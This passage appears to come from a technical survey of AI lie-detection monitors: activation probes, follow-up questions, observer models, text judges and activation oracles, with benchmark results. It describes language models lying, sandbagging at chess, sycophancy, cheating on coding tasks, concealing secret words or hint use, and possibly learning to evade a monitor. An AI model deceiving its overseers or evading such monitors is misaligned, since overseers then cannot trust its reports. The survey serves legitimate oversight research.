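A quadratic probe can detect a mismatch when the model has stored both sides but not the result. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, developed a version that can run at several levels of cost. Their *truncated polynomial classifier* starts with a linear probe on z, the average activation over a prompt, and adds terms of higher degree:

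score = w₀ + w·z + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + Σᵣ μᵣ(vᵣ·z)³ + …

The probes went up to degree five, with 64 directions for each degree above the first. Using powers of weighted sums greatly reduces the number of weights. In Gemma 3 27B, where z has 5,376 entries, the squared terms have about 344,000 weights, compared with about 14.5 million for a full quadratic probe.

Oldfield and colleagues train one degree at a time. They fit the linear probe and freeze it, then fit the squared terms to improve on it, and so on. Every shorter version of the sum is therefore also a working classifier, so a developer can stop at whatever degree the budget allows.

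The monitor can also set the degree for each prompt. It computes the linear score first and adds the next term only if the estimated probability of harm lies between τ and 1 − τ, where the developer chooses the cutoff τ. Many prompts are clear cases, so this cascade often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe.

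Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests from a dataset called WildGuardMix. These are the F1 scores in percent:

| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Polynomial, degree five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. In two categories, requests for individuals' private information and social stereotypes, its accuracy was almost 10 points higher on Gemma. On ToxicChat, a separate dataset in which about 7% of prompts are toxic, 44% of its alarms were correct, compared with 33% for the linear probe, although the two datasets also define harm differently.

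Harmfulness is close to an attribute of a request, and linear probes already detect it well. Product terms could matter much more for detecting a mismatch. In the bridge example, a single squared term is enough, because (s − a)² is 0 for every match and 4 for every mismatch.

The cascade may suit mismatches less well. If all four combinations of belief and assertion are equally common and the model has not stored the comparison, the linear score is uninformative and every statement must go to the next stage. If some combinations are more common in the training data, the linear probe may learn to give confident scores based on the assertion alone. The monitor then stops early on the statements whose scores the squared terms could have corrected.

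Averaging over tokens causes another problem when a reply makes several claims, because a product of averages also multiplies the belief about one claim by the assertion of another. An attention-based probe can instead learn which tokens to read. In *Telling FIBS*, the probes that read many tokens did much better than the linear probes on Kimi K3, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the products.

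### Asking the model

A follow-up question such as "Did you lie?" can get the model to compare its assertion with its belief at a known token position. Tokens after the question can attend both to the assertion and to whatever in the context informed the belief. The monitor reads the activation at the answer, or just the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This works only if the model still has access to what it believed and works out the answer internally, even if it goes on to deny the lie. A developer can ask the question in a copy of the conversation so that it does not affect what the model does next.

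This design may work better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, two of which use follow-up questions, on prompted lies by 31 models. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. All but the detector that reads the model's written reasoning did much worse on lies that models were trained to tell. Those lies came from only two base models, so it is unknown whether detectors also catch trained lies better in more capable models.

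Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to improve the answers by training. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one, a model had a reason to play chess badly. In another, it followed a hint to a wrong quiz answer and then justified the answer without mentioning the hint. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, using half the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing:

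| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned, familiar kinds of lie | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned, new kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted only | 0.46–0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | 0.98–0.99 |

Fine-tuning can change the computation throughout the model, so it can learn far more complicated functions than a probe can. The limits of linear readout therefore cannot explain fine-tuning's poor results on new lies. Combining more datasets did not help, and training transferred better between datasets that were similar on the surface. Training on false claims that the model could not do a task with ASCII characters helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

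The result for Qwen is encouraging, but each model judged its own lies, so the two prompted scores come from different test data. In some settings, the system prompt instructed the model to lie, which makes detection trivial for anyone who can read the whole transcript. The labels are uncertain because GPT-5 changed about 25% of them when it checked them.

All the models did better when asked whether *another* AI had lied. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when asked about itself. A model may also lack access to the reason for its answer. In the quiz setting, it may have followed the hint without keeping a record of this that it could use when writing the justification. The justification would then be false but would not contradict anything the model represented as true, so a monitor would have no mismatch to detect.

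*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model with a separate *observer* role, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can attend to its activations. Its training questions asked what the assistant was about to do, or which hidden instruction explained an answer, and the researchers took the correct answers from the assistant's actual behaviour. They then compared several methods on five new tests, including sycophancy, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, all with Qwen3.6-27B:

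| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| observer | 0.907 |
| same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| another, more capable model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| activation oracle (a readout in words) | 0.796 |
| plain follow-up question | 0.776 |

Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights with the assistant helps. Observer training also changed the assistant, and a plain follow-up question scored 0.892 on new transcripts from the changed assistant. The comparison did not include linear or quadratic probes, the coding test had only 40 cases, and none of the tests used a model with a trained hidden goal. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could learn to evade the observer.

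### When a judge guesses the belief

A judge that reads only a model's text can often guess what the model believes. EleutherAI's text-only method had a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answer the user's question with the suspect's reply hidden. The judge then broke the reply into separate claims and decided whether it was deceptive. In effect, this compares the suspect's claims with the judge's knowledge, which stands in for the suspect's belief. The method had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised it only to 0.945.

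EleutherAI tested the stand-in with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had answered half of them correctly five times out of five and the other half incorrectly every time. The group paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judges still separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Qwen's own ability to answer the question was a better predictor, at about 0.82.

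The judges performed at chance on models' denials about themselves that had no factual answer to check. This kind of judge therefore cannot replace reading activations to detect hidden goals, where two models can give the same denial and only one of them is lying.

### Readouts in words

Probes answer only the question they were trained for. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and give it a prompt with placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder, after the second layer, they add an activation v from the target:

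h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the oracle's own activation h. The training set had about a million examples, covering questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting nearby text. After training, the oracles could extract some information that appeared nowhere in the text. For models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, an oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

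In principle, a developer could ask an oracle directly whether a model believes what it has just said, but results from the closest tests are discouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested whether an oracle could tell if a user's stated preference had influenced an answer. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60 on 20 prompts. Another test placed each of 54 short passages after both a complete maths problem and one with missing information. The passage was identical in both cases, but the model's activations should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 passages.

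Jakkli and colleagues suspect that oracles often reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. The oracle did better when they pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the change before it was visible in the text, so oracles do read some information from activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, got more specific answers from oracles by training them on questions that are hard to answer from the text alone but plausibly answerable from the activations. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention a lie is weak evidence of honesty, because a concept may be present in the activations without the oracle being able to put it into words, a distinction drawn in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). A developer may also have no clean model to build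 the oracle from. In one experiment, an oracle built from a model that already had a hidden quirk rarely identified it.

Lists of words from a model's verbalizable workspace may reveal a topic rather than a lie. A small pilot on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model measured how strongly words that the model avoided saying were active in its workspace. One pair of prompts asked whether Taiwan and Iceland are sovereign countries. For proper nouns, the measure separated answers that seemed to conceal something from the controls with an AUROC of 0.97. But prompts about China that were unrelated to the suspected concealment produced a signal 89% as strong. Training the model to give the approved answers raised the signal, and also raised it for unrelated words. The pilot covered one model and one political topic, and it did not establish what the model believed.

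### What to test before relying on a monitor

The test data should vary both sides of the relation independently. For lies, the developer should include equal numbers of all four combinations of belief and assertion and measure the error rate for each separately. The developer can keep the sentence "The bridge is safe" fixed and change what the model believes, then keep the belief fixed and change the sentence. A probe that reads only one side will fail one of these tests.

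Probes fitted on pairs of instructions need a further control. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) includes seven instruction pairs about behaviours other than deception. If a probe fitted on one of these does as well as a deception probe, a high score is not evidence that either probe detects deception.

The test should also include kinds of mismatch that were not used in fitting at all, some of them produced by training rather than by a prompt. A random split of one dataset does not provide this. Scores can differ greatly between datasets, even within one competition. In EleutherAI's competition, the organisers' baseline judge had an average AUROC of 0.961 on one of the two validation datasets and 0.53 to 0.61 on the other, depending on the model.

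Developers should set the threshold before seeing the test results. On the easier of those two datasets, the same judge had a balanced accuracy of only 0.821 because it ranked the answers well but its threshold was badly placed. Developers should also keep the probe's weights fixed. When Jayabahu varied the Llama model's system prompt, probes refitted for each of 14 prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, while the AUROC of a single frozen probe never fell below 0.875. A developer who refits the probe after every update could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

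The false-alarm rate has to be very low when lies are rare, and confirming a low rate takes many honest statements. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent honest statements, the developer can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still produce about 100 false alarms per 100,000 honest statements.

How good a monitor has to be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a *strong hope*, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. With the threshold corrected, the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 statements were lies, it would catch 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That could be enough for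 an audit team that has time to read about 1,070 transcripts. It would do much less for the strong hope, because if a statement raised no alarm, the probability that it was a lie would fall only from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,700.
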